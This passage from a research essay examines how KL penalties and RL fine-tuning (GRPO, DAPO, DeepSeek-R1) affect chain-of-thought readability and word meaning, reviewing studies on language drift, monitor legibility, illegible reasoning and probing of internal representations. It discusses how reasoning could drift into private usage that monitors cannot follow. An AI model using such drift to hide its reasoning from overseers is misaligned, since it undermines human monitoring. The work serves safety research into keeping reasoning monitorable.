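GRPO as first published includes a KL penalty, which *DAPO* removes. The paper briefly argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model that learns long chains of thought can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. This explains why a penalty might hold back learning, but it doesn't address whether the model's words stay readable without one.

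*DAPO* reports that its model, trained without a penalty, scored 50 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with a penalty scored 47 after twice as many training steps. But the two recipes differ in many ways, and the paper's list of measured improvements does not include removing the penalty. The developers also noticed gibberish and repetition in very long responses, which they addressed by changing how the algorithm averages over tokens so that long responses, and any bad patterns in them, count for more. Later work, such as *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), often adopts the whole recipe and so trains without a penalty by default.

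DeepSeek kept the penalty but regularly replaced the reference model with the latest policy. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. In the run that *Scaling Up RL* describes, NVIDIA's developers reset the reference model when test scores fell or stopped improving. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model rewarded for shorter reasoning. Such a model could learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason, but a penalty toward a regularly updated reference makes it shorten its reasoning gradually.

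| Model | Starting point | β | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretrained model | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1, first reinforcement stage | Model fine-tuned on readable examples | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model | Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0001 | Reset when progress stalled |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO | Pretrained model | None | None |

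Some current software uses much larger values. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture, the training library open-instruct has a fixed β of 0.05.

Resetting the reference model weakens the penalty more than the value of β suggests. If two stages use the same reward and each reaches its optimum, a reset between them gives the same policy as a single stage with half the β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare resets with lowering β in RLHF. Dividing β by the stage number worked better than a fixed β but not as well as resets. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the good responses found in the previous stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stages of 400. If each stage had reached its optimum, the final policy would have matched one trained with a penalty toward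 the original model and a β of about 0.00004.

Within one stretch, the effect of a β of 0.001 can be negligible or strong, depending on how widespread the change is. Always choosing a word that the reference model gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 nats, which lowers the objective by only 0.0046. The choice still raises the objective overall if it makes a correct answer half a percentage point more likely. But a drift of 0.1 nats per token over a chain of 10,000 tokens adds up to 1,000 nats and lowers the objective by 1, the full reward for a correct answer. These figures are approximate because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. A low β therefore discourages a wholesale change of style in long responses while barely penalizing a few odd words, which are all that a private vocabulary needs.

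Developers disagree about whether a small penalty helps. *Scaling Up RL* compared a β of zero with a β of 0.0001. Without the penalty, the entropy of the model's output dropped sharply early in training. The penalty reduced the drop, as did raising the upper clipping limit, which *DAPO* also does. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that arguments for dropping the penalty apply mainly to pretrained models, whereas its own model could already write coherent chains of thought. In the visual-spatial experiments, training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a β of 0.0001 prevented this. The developers thought this might be specific to that kind of problem. *The Choice of Divergence* found that after GRPO or DAPO training without a penalty, models solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts at each. These results concern stability and variety. They don't show whether the penalty preserves the meanings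 of words, since a model could keep its variety and still use "check" to mean "guess".

### What the usual KL term penalises

The KL penalty in a training program is an estimate computed from sampled tokens, and the details of the estimate affect what it discourages. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two estimates. K1 is the log ratio that earlier gave 1.61 for "delightful" and −0.59 for "good" after "The meal was":

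K1 = ln(π/ref)

K3 adds a correction that makes the estimate less variable and never negative:

K3 = ref/π − 1 + ln(π/ref)

In the same example, K3 is 0.81 for "delightful" and 0.21 for "good", which averages to the same 0.51 nats as K1.

A developer can put either estimate in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. InstructGPT's method subtracts it from the reward, so the algorithm treats it as part of the score. GRPO puts it in the loss, so the algorithm directly computes how changing the network would change the estimate. Shah and colleagues show that an estimate with the right average value can still push the network in the wrong direction.

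| Estimate and placement | Correct direction on average | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No, the average push is zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

Using the K1 estimate of the KL divergence directly in the loss fails because raising one word's probability lowers the others', and the effects on the estimate cancel out on average. A developer who did this would see a correct KL value in the training log, but the penalty would only add noise.

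GRPO puts the K3 estimator in the loss, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way. Shah and colleagues derive the gradient of this term and find that, on average, it equals the gradient of the forward KL at each token. The developers write reverse KL in their objective, but training pulls the policy back toward the reference model mostly as a forward KL penalty would. The gradient also ignores how the choice of one token changes the divergence at later tokens.

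The difference affects vocabulary. A language model gives each word a numerical score before it produces probabilities, and a penalty pushes these scores up or down. The table shows how strongly it pushes one word's score, before multiplying by β, when the other words keep their relative odds.

| Word's probability in the reference | In the policy | Reverse KL (K1 in the reward) | Forward KL (K3 in the loss) |
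|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0005 upward | 0.0099 upward |
| 1% | 50% | 1.15 downward | 0.49 downward |
| One in a million | 50% | 3.45 downward | 0.50 downward |

K3 in the loss pushes about 20 times harder than K1 in the reward to restore a word that the policy has nearly dropped. But it pushes less hard against a new word, and almost equally hard whether that word is unusual or nearly impossible under the reference model. The most common penalty in RLVR, K3 in the loss, therefore largely lacks reverse KL's main protection against private usage, which is its heavy penalty on words that the reference model would almost never write.

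Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with several values of β. Using the K1 estimate in the reward produced the best-performing models, on mathematics and on other kinds of task. They also found that a KL penalty can stabilise training when the responses come from an outdated copy of the policy, which is common because it is faster. They measured task performance, so the effect of each estimate on readable language is inferred from the formulas.

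### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of a chain of thought becoming hard to read. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. This happened despite a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 and a reference model that was updated during training. The mixing might have been worse without the penalty, but DeepSeek did not report a matching run to test this.

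The penalty could do little to prevent language mixing. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the pretrained model, which had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. If the reference model would switch from English to Chinese at a given point once in 10,000 times, the first Chinese word adds 9.2 nats to the KL divergence, or 0.0092 to the penalty after multiplying by the coefficient of 0.001. The following words add much less, because the reference model assigns a higher probability to Chinese after a Chinese word.

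The words in such a passage may keep their usual senses. A bilingual reader can follow "the sum is 偶数" (an even number), although someone who reads only English can't. In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a related effect in multilingual models, whose reasoning reverts to the dominant language of pretraining even when the question is in another language. The person who asked may then find the reasoning harder to read, but the words need not have new meanings.

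DeepSeek also tracked words that signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training, though some of the increase must reflect the responses becoming much longer. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. In the paper's example, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and then goes back over an equation, which is how a person would use the word. "Wait" became more frequent without any sign of a new meaning, much like "smile" in the happy continuations of 2019.

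### Making the reasoning readable again

To make DeepSeek-R1's reasoning easier to read, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. Another model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. The developers then fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of these examples before starting reinforcement learning. Because of the rewriting, R1 also writes "I" more often, whereas R1-Zero mostly wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek chose "I" because users found it engaging, but warns that it may lead them to trust the model too much.

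During reinforcement learning, the developers added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. When they tested it on a smaller 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistent throughout training. Without it, the model mixed languages steadily more as training went on. Scores with the reward were about the same on the mathematics benchmark and slightly lower on the coding benchmark.

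Improving readability can therefore reduce performance, but in this test the drop was small and limited to code. The results from the full pipeline are less clear.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | R1 after the first reinforcement stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
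| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The final R1 model was slightly better than R1-Zero at one mathematics competition and much better at coding, but worse at the other competition and at science questions. R1 was trained again from the pretrained model, with different data and stages, so these differences can't be attributed to readability alone. DeepSeek attributes the initial drop to the small number of readable examples.

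The language-consistency reward is based on which language each word belongs to. A chain of thought that used "even" for odd numbers throughout would score as highly as an ordinary one, as long as every word was English.

### Comparing the legibility of RLVR and SFT

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, by Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller, tests whether RLVR makes reasoning harder to follow. Besides the theorems discussed earlier, it reports an experiment on three pretrained models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with written solutions. Sullivan and Koller chose small models partly because even an easy task would be hard for them, just as difficult research problems are hard for a large model.

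They trained each model by RLVR and, separately, by SFT on the written solutions. After searching for good settings, they ran each combination with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total. To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small instruction-tuned models from different families read each fragment without the question and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. If the reasoning is easy to follow, readers should be able to predict the answer it leads to.

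| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same at matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to sibling models, RLVR minus SFT | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same at matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning of the RLVR models was less legible than that of the SFT models, while for Qwen there was practically no difference. The legibility figures are areas under a curve that plots the difference at each cut. Sullivan and Koller do not state the units, but if the horizontal axis ran from 0 to 0.9, Qwen's 0.56 would require an average difference of 62 percentage points, which seems too large. They probably counted each cut as one unit. In that case Llama's −0.24 is an average gap of less than 3 percentage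 points, and the signs of the figures are more informative than their sizes.

A less accurate model might be harder to follow because it reasons badly. To check this, Sullivan and Koller saved versions of the models throughout training. For Llama and Gemma, where SFT had done better, they compared the final RLVR models with SFT versions of similar accuracy. For Qwen, where RLVR had done better, they used less accurate RLVR versions. The results hardly changed, so accuracy doesn't seem to explain the gap.

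They also checked that the models relied on their reasoning. Replacing a chain of thought with one of similar length from another question sharply lowered the probability of the model's original answer. For the RLVR models, the average drop ranged from 34 percentage points in one Gemma run to 92 in one Qwen run.

A more serious limitation is that Sullivan and Koller measured legibility only after training, so they can't tell whether RLVR made Llama and Gemma harder to follow or SFT made them easier. SFT could well have made them more legible than the pretrained models, because it trains a model to imitate clear written solutions. Measuring the pretrained models' legibility would distinguish between the two explanations.

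It is also uncertain how much of the gap involves word meaning. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 before a 30% discount. The RLVR-trained Llama model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount, and gave the cost of grooming as $70. Sullivan and Koller read this as a shift in what "the cost of the dog" refers to. It could equally be careless phrasing that a person who knew the question would barely notice.

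A Gemma example comes closer to private usage. In the problem, Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily. The RLVR model correctly worked out that Amy had 70, then wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100, added 20, and got the right answer of 120. The arithmetic works if "Lily's total" means 50 friends for each girl, but a literal reader will think that Lily has 100 friends. However, these are selected examples from very weak models, and one of the SFT examples contains "15 - 15 = 5".

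### Did the runs include a KL penalty?

Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR with SFT, not runs with and without a KL penalty, so their experiment cannot show how the penalty affects legibility. Their RLVR runs used DAPO, which normally has no penalty. The paper lists the learning rate, group size, temperature, batch size, number of passes through the data and clipping limits, but no KL coefficient (β). It does not state that the penalty was absent, but the most likely reading is that neither the RLVR nor the SFT runs used one.

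*Scaling Up RL* and Shah and colleagues varied β but evaluated only entropy, stability or task performance. Researchers could connect this work to Sullivan and Koller's by training Llama with DAPO at several values of β, using a fixed reference model, and giving the resulting reasoning to the same readers. But this would mainly measure whether a reader can predict the answer. To test for private meanings, researchers would also need to replace a word in the reasoning, such as "check" with "guess", and see whether the model continued as before.

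### Separate runs and new tasks

Sullivan and Koller tested whether different RLVR runs change a model's language in the same way. They replaced the three outside readers with sibling models, which had the same starting point and type of training but different random seeds. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR models predicted one another's answers less well than SFT models did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, so training a monitor on the same task would not guarantee that it could follow another model's reasoning.

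Some of this difference is expected because the SFT models all imitated the same written solutions, whereas nothing in RLVR pushed separate runs toward a common style. The difference still supports the idea that the direction of drift under RLVR depends partly on chance. It is weaker evidence that the runs developed private languages, since two people with different note-taking styles may also find each other's notes harder to follow.

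Qwen was the exception on both tests, which Sullivan and Koller attribute to how much the pretrained model could already do. The pretrained models often answered a question and then kept inventing and answering new ones until they reached the length limit. The reward counted only the last answer, which was correct in 20% of Qwen's responses. In another 41%, the first answer was correct but the last was not. Qwen could therefore gain 41 percentage points by learning to stop, about two-thirds of its total improvement. For the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, first-answer and last-answer accuracy add up to only 8% and 3%, so most of their gains had to come from better problem-solving.

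From this, Sullivan and Koller propose that language drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. When a task needs only skills the model already has, RLVR makes its existing good responses more common without changing its language. When the task is new to the model, the model has to find unfamiliar ways of reasoning, which may bring unfamiliar ways of writing. They cite ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that models can develop new behaviour on new tasks.

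Three models and one dataset provide little evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen is the only model for which the task was familiar, and it differs from the other two in size and pretraining data as well as initial skill. The task was hardest for Gemma, yet Gemma's gap was smaller than Llama's. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely to learn much, so its weights could not move far. This is plausible, but it means the hypothesis predicts the most drift on tasks that are new but learnable, and it is hard to specify in advance which tasks those are. Training the same model on a familiar and an unfamiliar task would be a better test.

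### Why reinforcement learning may stay close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning favours solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model. Sullivan and Koller use this idea to explain why language should stay stable on familiar tasks. If the idea is right, dropping the KL penalty may matter less than it seems.

The likely reason is that the policy learns from its own responses. If it already solves a problem half the time, the closest policy that always solves it is the same policy with the failed responses filtered out, which is only 0.69 nats away. SFT pulls the model toward the developer's examples, even if they are very different from the model's own writing. A response that the policy never produces cannot be rewarded, so an invented vocabulary has to develop from something the model already writes occasionally.

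The protection is weakest on hard problems, where the filtered model is much further from its starting point and the few correct responses may be unusual. Real training can also change the model much more than necessary, as the random gains of "hence" illustrate. The model may end up close to its starting point on familiar problems and much further away on new ones, which would fit Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis.

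A model that stays close to the original can also be hard to follow. *RL's Razor* predicts that RLVR should leave a model nearer to its starting point than SFT does, yet Sullivan and Koller found the SFT versions of Llama and Gemma more legible than the RLVR versions. Both can be true if the pretrained models explained their reasoning poorly and SFT moved them toward clearer text. In that case, a KL penalty toward the pretrained models would have preserved their poor explanations.

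### Illegible passages that may still help the model

Larger models can produce passages that look much stranger than "the cost of the dog". Sullivan and Koller report that Jose (2025), in *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, found text that seemed nonsensical within otherwise valid reasoning from frontier models, and that removing this text considerably lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that the text was useful to the model and, in that sense, legible to it.

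If that interpretation is correct, these passages have a private role that counting unusual words cannot detect. But removing text also shortens the reasoning and breaks its continuity, which could lower performance even if the words carried no information. The researchers could instead replace each illegible passage with an equally long one from another problem, much as Sullivan and Koller swapped whole chains of thought. If performance fell only when the passage came from the wrong problem, its content must have mattered. They could also translate the passage into plain English and see whether the model still reached the same answer.

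## Probing the internal representations of models before and after fine-tuning

A model's internal activations might reveal whether it uses "check" to mean "guess", which word counts cannot show. These activations are lists of numbers, one for each token, that the model revises layer by layer before giving probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. Researchers can record these activations before and after fine-tuning and compare how the two versions represent the same text.

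### Finding a concept and comparing it across two checkpoints

To find how a model represents a concept, researchers collect two sets of examples that differ mainly in that concept. For refusal, one set might contain harmful requests and the other harmless ones. They run both sets through the model, record the activations at the last token of each prompt, and average the activations within each set. The difference between the two averages is the concept direction. Researchers can then measure how far a new text's activations lie along this direction to estimate which set the text resembles.

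Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), with length √(4² + 3²) = 5. After fine-tuning, the same prompts give averages of (4.2, 1) and (1, −1.4). The difference is now (3.2, 2.4), with length 4. The separation ratio is the new length divided by the old one, here 4/5 = 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the two averages have moved closer together.

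The separation ratio can miss a change of direction. If the new difference were (−3, 4), its length would still be 5 and the ratio 1, although the new direction is at right angles to the old one. Cosine similarity detects this, since it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The ratio also ignores how widely the prompts scatter around their averages, so two sets with a ratio of 0.8 may be as easy to tell apart as before. In probe transfer, a more practical comparison, researchers train a classifier on one version's activations and test it on the other's. High accuracy means that both versions represent the distinction compatibly.

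### Supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, by James Elcock and colleagues, comes closest to testing how a KL penalty affects internal representations. They trained each of four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and, separately, on programming problems, using either SFT on reference solutions or RLVR. For two of the models, they also added a KL penalty to SFT and varied β.

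They then measured 15 behaviours that had little to do with either task, such as refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully, agreeing with users' mistaken opinions and accepting correction. Drift, the absolute change from the original model, averaged 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR across all four models. The next table covers the two models trained with different values of β. It sorts 112 comparisons by whether the change was clearly real, shown to be smaller than 5 points, or neither.

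| β in SFT | Mean drift (points) | Shifted | Equivalent to original | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the drift, while the weakest had little effect. In SFT, the prediction loss is in nats, so a β of 0.5 makes a nat of divergence count half as much as a nat of prediction loss. These values of β are not comparable with those in reward training, where β converts nats into reward.

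Across the four models, ordinary SFT improved 28 of 60 measures and worsened 30. A stronger penalty pulled both the improvements and the declines back toward the original model. Because the reference was an instruction-tuned model, the penalty preserved the behavior of a trained assistant rather than the ordinary usage of human text.

Elcock and colleagues computed the penalty only on mathematics and code, so training never compared the fine-tuned and reference models' responses to harmful requests. The penalty must have protected refusal indirectly, presumably because the same weights affect both kinds of text. If this also holds for vocabulary, a penalty computed on one kind of text could help preserve word use in another.

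The RLVR runs all used a β of 0.005, so they don't show how much of the low drift was due to the penalty. Reinforcement learning may preserve representations for other reasons. *RL's Razor* reports that similarity to the base model's representations was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, and *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that RLVR rotates a model's features much less than SFT does.

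### Changes in seven concept directions

Elcock and colleagues also measured separation ratios for seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each concept and model, they used the layer where the two sets of examples were easiest to tell apart. SFT brought the averages closer together for several concepts, including refusal, while RLVR mostly left them in place. The KL penalty had an intermediate effect. When Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, its refusal ratio was 0.87 with β at 0.05 and 0.92 at higher values. The difference is small, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

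Changes in the separation ratio correlated positively with changes in behaviour for refusal and self-awareness (both 0.81), stereotyping (0.69), corrigibility (0.65) and coordination (0.57), but negatively for sycophancy (−0.78) and power-seeking (−0.95). The researchers suggest that the directions for these last two may encode the absence of the behaviour, or that the behavioural score may be reversed. The first explanation cannot account for the negative sign, because the distance between two averages is the same whichever one is subtracted from the other.

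The correlations may also be less specific than they look. SFT changed most things more than RLVR did, so almost any internal measure of change would correlate with almost any behavioural one. A better test would be whether the refusal ratio predicts refusal more accurately than the other six ratios do.

During SFT, some behaviours, including sycophancy, moved away from those of the original model and later partly recovered, while the representations kept moving away throughout. A model can therefore return to something like its old behaviour with different internal representations.

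All seven concepts are kinds of behaviour, and a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests doesn't show whether "check" has kept its sense. To adapt the method to words, researchers could collect passages in which a writer verifies a result and passages in which a writer guesses, find the direction that separates them in the reference model, and see which side the fine-tuned model's own uses of "check" fall on. Repeating this at several values of β would directly test whether the penalty preserves the word's role.

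### How many features survive fine-tuning

Concept directions reveal changes only in concepts that researchers thought to test. A sparse autoencoder searches more widely. It is a small network that learns thousands of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a joke or a request for a summary. A crosscoder learns features for two models at once. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the tuned model, but the same strength in both at each token. If a feature helps describe only the tuned model, its direction in the base model shrinks to zero length.

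*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B with that of its chat version. Of 73,728 features, 62,373 (85%) had directions of similar length in both models. Only 134 belonged to the chat model alone and 5 to the base model alone, and most of the rest fell in between. The chat-only features responded to things like harmful requests, false claims by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that separate conversation turns. The chat-only features seem to concern how to behave as an assistant more than what words mean.

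The number of new features found depends heavily on the method. An older kind of crosscoder penalises the length of each direction, which can shrink a weakly used feature to zero in the base model even though the model has it. It can also use different dictionary entries for the same feature in the two models. Minder and colleagues trained one on the same Gemma models and found that about two-thirds of the 3,176 features it classified as chat-only were also present in the base model. They repeated the comparison on other models.

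| Tuned model | Tuned-only features, newer method | Tuned-only features, older method | False share, older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 134 | 3,176 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 97 | 2,442 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 17 | 1,844 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical text | 0 | 246 | 96% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 0 | 59 | 98% |

In the last two rows, the starting model had already been fine-tuned. NVIDIA trained the reasoning model by prolonged reinforcement learning, starting from the same distilled model as the run in *Scaling Up RL*. The newer method found no feature that existed only after this training. If the training gave any words private roles, it probably did so by changing how the model uses existing features, although a dictionary can miss rare or faint features.

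The 85% share of common features can include features that changed, because a feature counted as shared if its two directions had similar lengths, even if they pointed different ways. In the Gemma comparison, only 61% of the shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which means an angle of less than about 26 degrees between the two directions.

Using a single strength for both models creates a more serious problem. A feature might respond to verification in the base model and to both verification and guessing in the tuned one, yet the crosscoder would still list it as one shared feature. The most important distinction for questions of word meaning is between a new feature and an old one that has become active in different places, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell them apart.

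The dictionary also leaves out much of what changes the output. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the difference between the two models as reconstructed by the crosscoder, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's output by 59% over full responses. Swapping in only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not capture reduced it slightly more.

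Comparing two separately trained dictionaries would be even riskier. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same layer of the same model, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features matched. A researcher who trained one dictionary before fine-tuning and another after could mistake this variation for drift.

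*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one fixed dictionary of features to track changes through training. Training strengthened features related to format and weakened those related to content. In a mathematics model, the suppressed features included ones for malformed characters, runaway line breaks and stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always encourage language mixing, though it seemed to in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one heavily trained run, responses to the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model learned to write only the answer. Its writing on other prompts stayed normal, and the features involved in reasoning stayed active.

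*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses one crosscoder to compare a base model with its SFT version and another to compare the same base model with its reinforcement-learning version. In both comparisons, most features were shared and strongly model-specific features were rare, but those rare features followed very different patterns after SFT and after reinforcement learning.

*Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that dictionaries trained on a base Gemma model reconstructed the activations of an instruction-tuned version almost as well as dictionaries trained on that version. It suggests that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds a few that matter less for predicting the next token. *DLM-Scope* (2026) finds that dictionaries also transfer well from base to tuned versions of a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to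 right, except at the deepest layer tested. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that base and instruction-tuned models behave alike up to about the middle layers and then diverge. A study that looks only at a middle layer may therefore underestimate the change.

Most of these comparisons use only one released tuned model per base model, so they cannot separate the effect of a KL penalty from the effects of the rest of the training.

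### Old directions with new uses

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether probes transfer from base models to tuned ones. They used simple true and false statements, such as ones that place a city in a country, to find a truthfulness direction in Llama-3.1-8B. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the base model classified the instruction-tuned model's activations about as accurately as a probe trained on the tuned model itself. Their accuracy never differed by more than 4 percentage points, and the base model's probe was sometimes more accurate. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's activations could also switch its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

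The refusal direction transferred less well from the base model to the instruction-tuned model. When Du and colleagues added the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction to its activations, it refused all of their harmless test requests. When they added the base model's direction instead, it refused 8%. Removing its own direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%.

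This may not mean that training moved the concept of refusal. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction may mainly have represented the harmfulness of a request. Contrasting the same examples can pick out different concepts in two models, so researchers need to check what a direction does before treating a change in it as a change of meaning.

In the same study, researchers gave one model a false statement and replaced some of its activations with those the other model had produced for a matching true statement. Copying from the base model into the tuned one almost always moved the answer toward "TRUE", but copying the other way often failed. The tuned model could still use the base model's representations of facts, but it had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use. These representations are internal, so the tuned model's text could still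 be clear to people.

A direction can also stay in place while its relation to other concepts changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) examines statements that are false because they flatter or agree with the user. Probes for ordinary truthfulness transferred fairly well to these statements in base models but much worse in chat models, because fine-tuning had moved the direction for sycophantic lies away from the other truth directions. A test with only plain factual statements, like the one by Du and colleagues, would not detect this change.

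In other cases the representation hardly changes but gains influence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, which carry information between tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that retrieve the right answer were essentially the same before and after instruction tuning. The heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt also existed in the base model, but the ten strongest had more than twice the effect after tuning (0.116 compared with 0.051). A probe could find the stated opinion equally well in both models, even though it had more influence in the tuned one. Similarly, a probe might correctly find "uncertain" in a reasoning model's activations even though it no longer affects the model's behavior.

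The vectors that a model uses to choose its words can also stay the same when its word use changes. In its last step, a language model compares its final activation with a vector for each token in the vocabulary and gives the highest probabilities to the tokens whose vectors fit best. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds that the main patterns in these vectors changed substantially when Qwen2.5-1.5B was instruction-tuned. Some patterns that had grouped punctuation and brackets came to group words from Turkish, Korean and English. In Gemma-2-2B, the patterns were almost identical before and after instruction tuning. But the Gemma model clearly writes differently after tuning, so changes elsewhere in the network must determine when it uses each word.

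### Similar outputs from different internals

A KL penalty doesn't compare the two models' activations, so it constrains them only as far as their output probabilities do.

If two models give the same probabilities in every context, their final activations must be related by an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch, provided that the activations and word vectors vary in every dimension. A linear probe can then read the same concepts from both, though it may need refitting. The result doesn't cover earlier layers, which can compute the same final activations in different ways. Even at the final layer, doubling every activation and halving every word vector would double the separation ratio without changing any probabilities.

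Nearly equal output distributions guarantee much less similarity between two models' representations than exactly equal ones do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation maps one model's final activations onto the other's. Their proof rearranges one model's word vectors, which gives each word different neighbours, and moves its activations so that each still fits the same word best. As the word vectors get longer, that word takes almost all the probability in both models, so the divergence approaches zero.

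KL divergence gives unlikely words very little weight, but a model's probabilities for them reflect how it relates words to one another. For example, suppose that after "The capital of France is", one model gives "Paris" a probability of 99.99%, "Lyon" 0.009% and "banana" 0.001%, and a second model swaps the last two probabilities. "Lyon" is nine times as likely as "banana" in the first model and one-ninth as likely in the second, but the KL divergence between the models is less than 0.0002 nats.

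A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), derives a limit on how large the logit distance can be for a given KL divergence, provided no probability is below some minimum. The logit distance compares the scores behind the probabilities, so it gives unlikely words as much weight as likely ones. But with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the limit still allows the squared logit distance to reach at least 24 million times the KL divergence, so it is of no practical use.

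They also showed the problem in trained networks. They trained a teacher network to identify 33 kinds of bird and one visible attribute of each bird, such as crest colour. They then trained student networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the kind of bird, either by minimising KL divergence or by matching the teacher's scores.

| Network | Accuracy on kind of bird | Accuracy of attribute probe |
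|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Students trained on scores | 92% | 72–75% |

The student trained on KL divergence identified birds slightly better than the teacher, so its answers gave no reason to suspect that a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the birds' attributes from its internal representations. A random guess at the attribute would be right 3% of the time.

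These were image classifiers, and Nielsen and colleagues leave experiments on language models to future work. The students also had to learn their own representations, whereas a fine-tuned policy starts as an exact copy of its reference model. The policy keeps that model's internal organisation except where training changes it, which probably explains much of the stability found with probes and feature dictionaries. A model distilled from another model's text does not start as a copy of that model. Even if the distilled model in *Scaling Up RL* matched R1's wording closely, those words might not have the same roles in its internal computation.

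## Word use observed in released models

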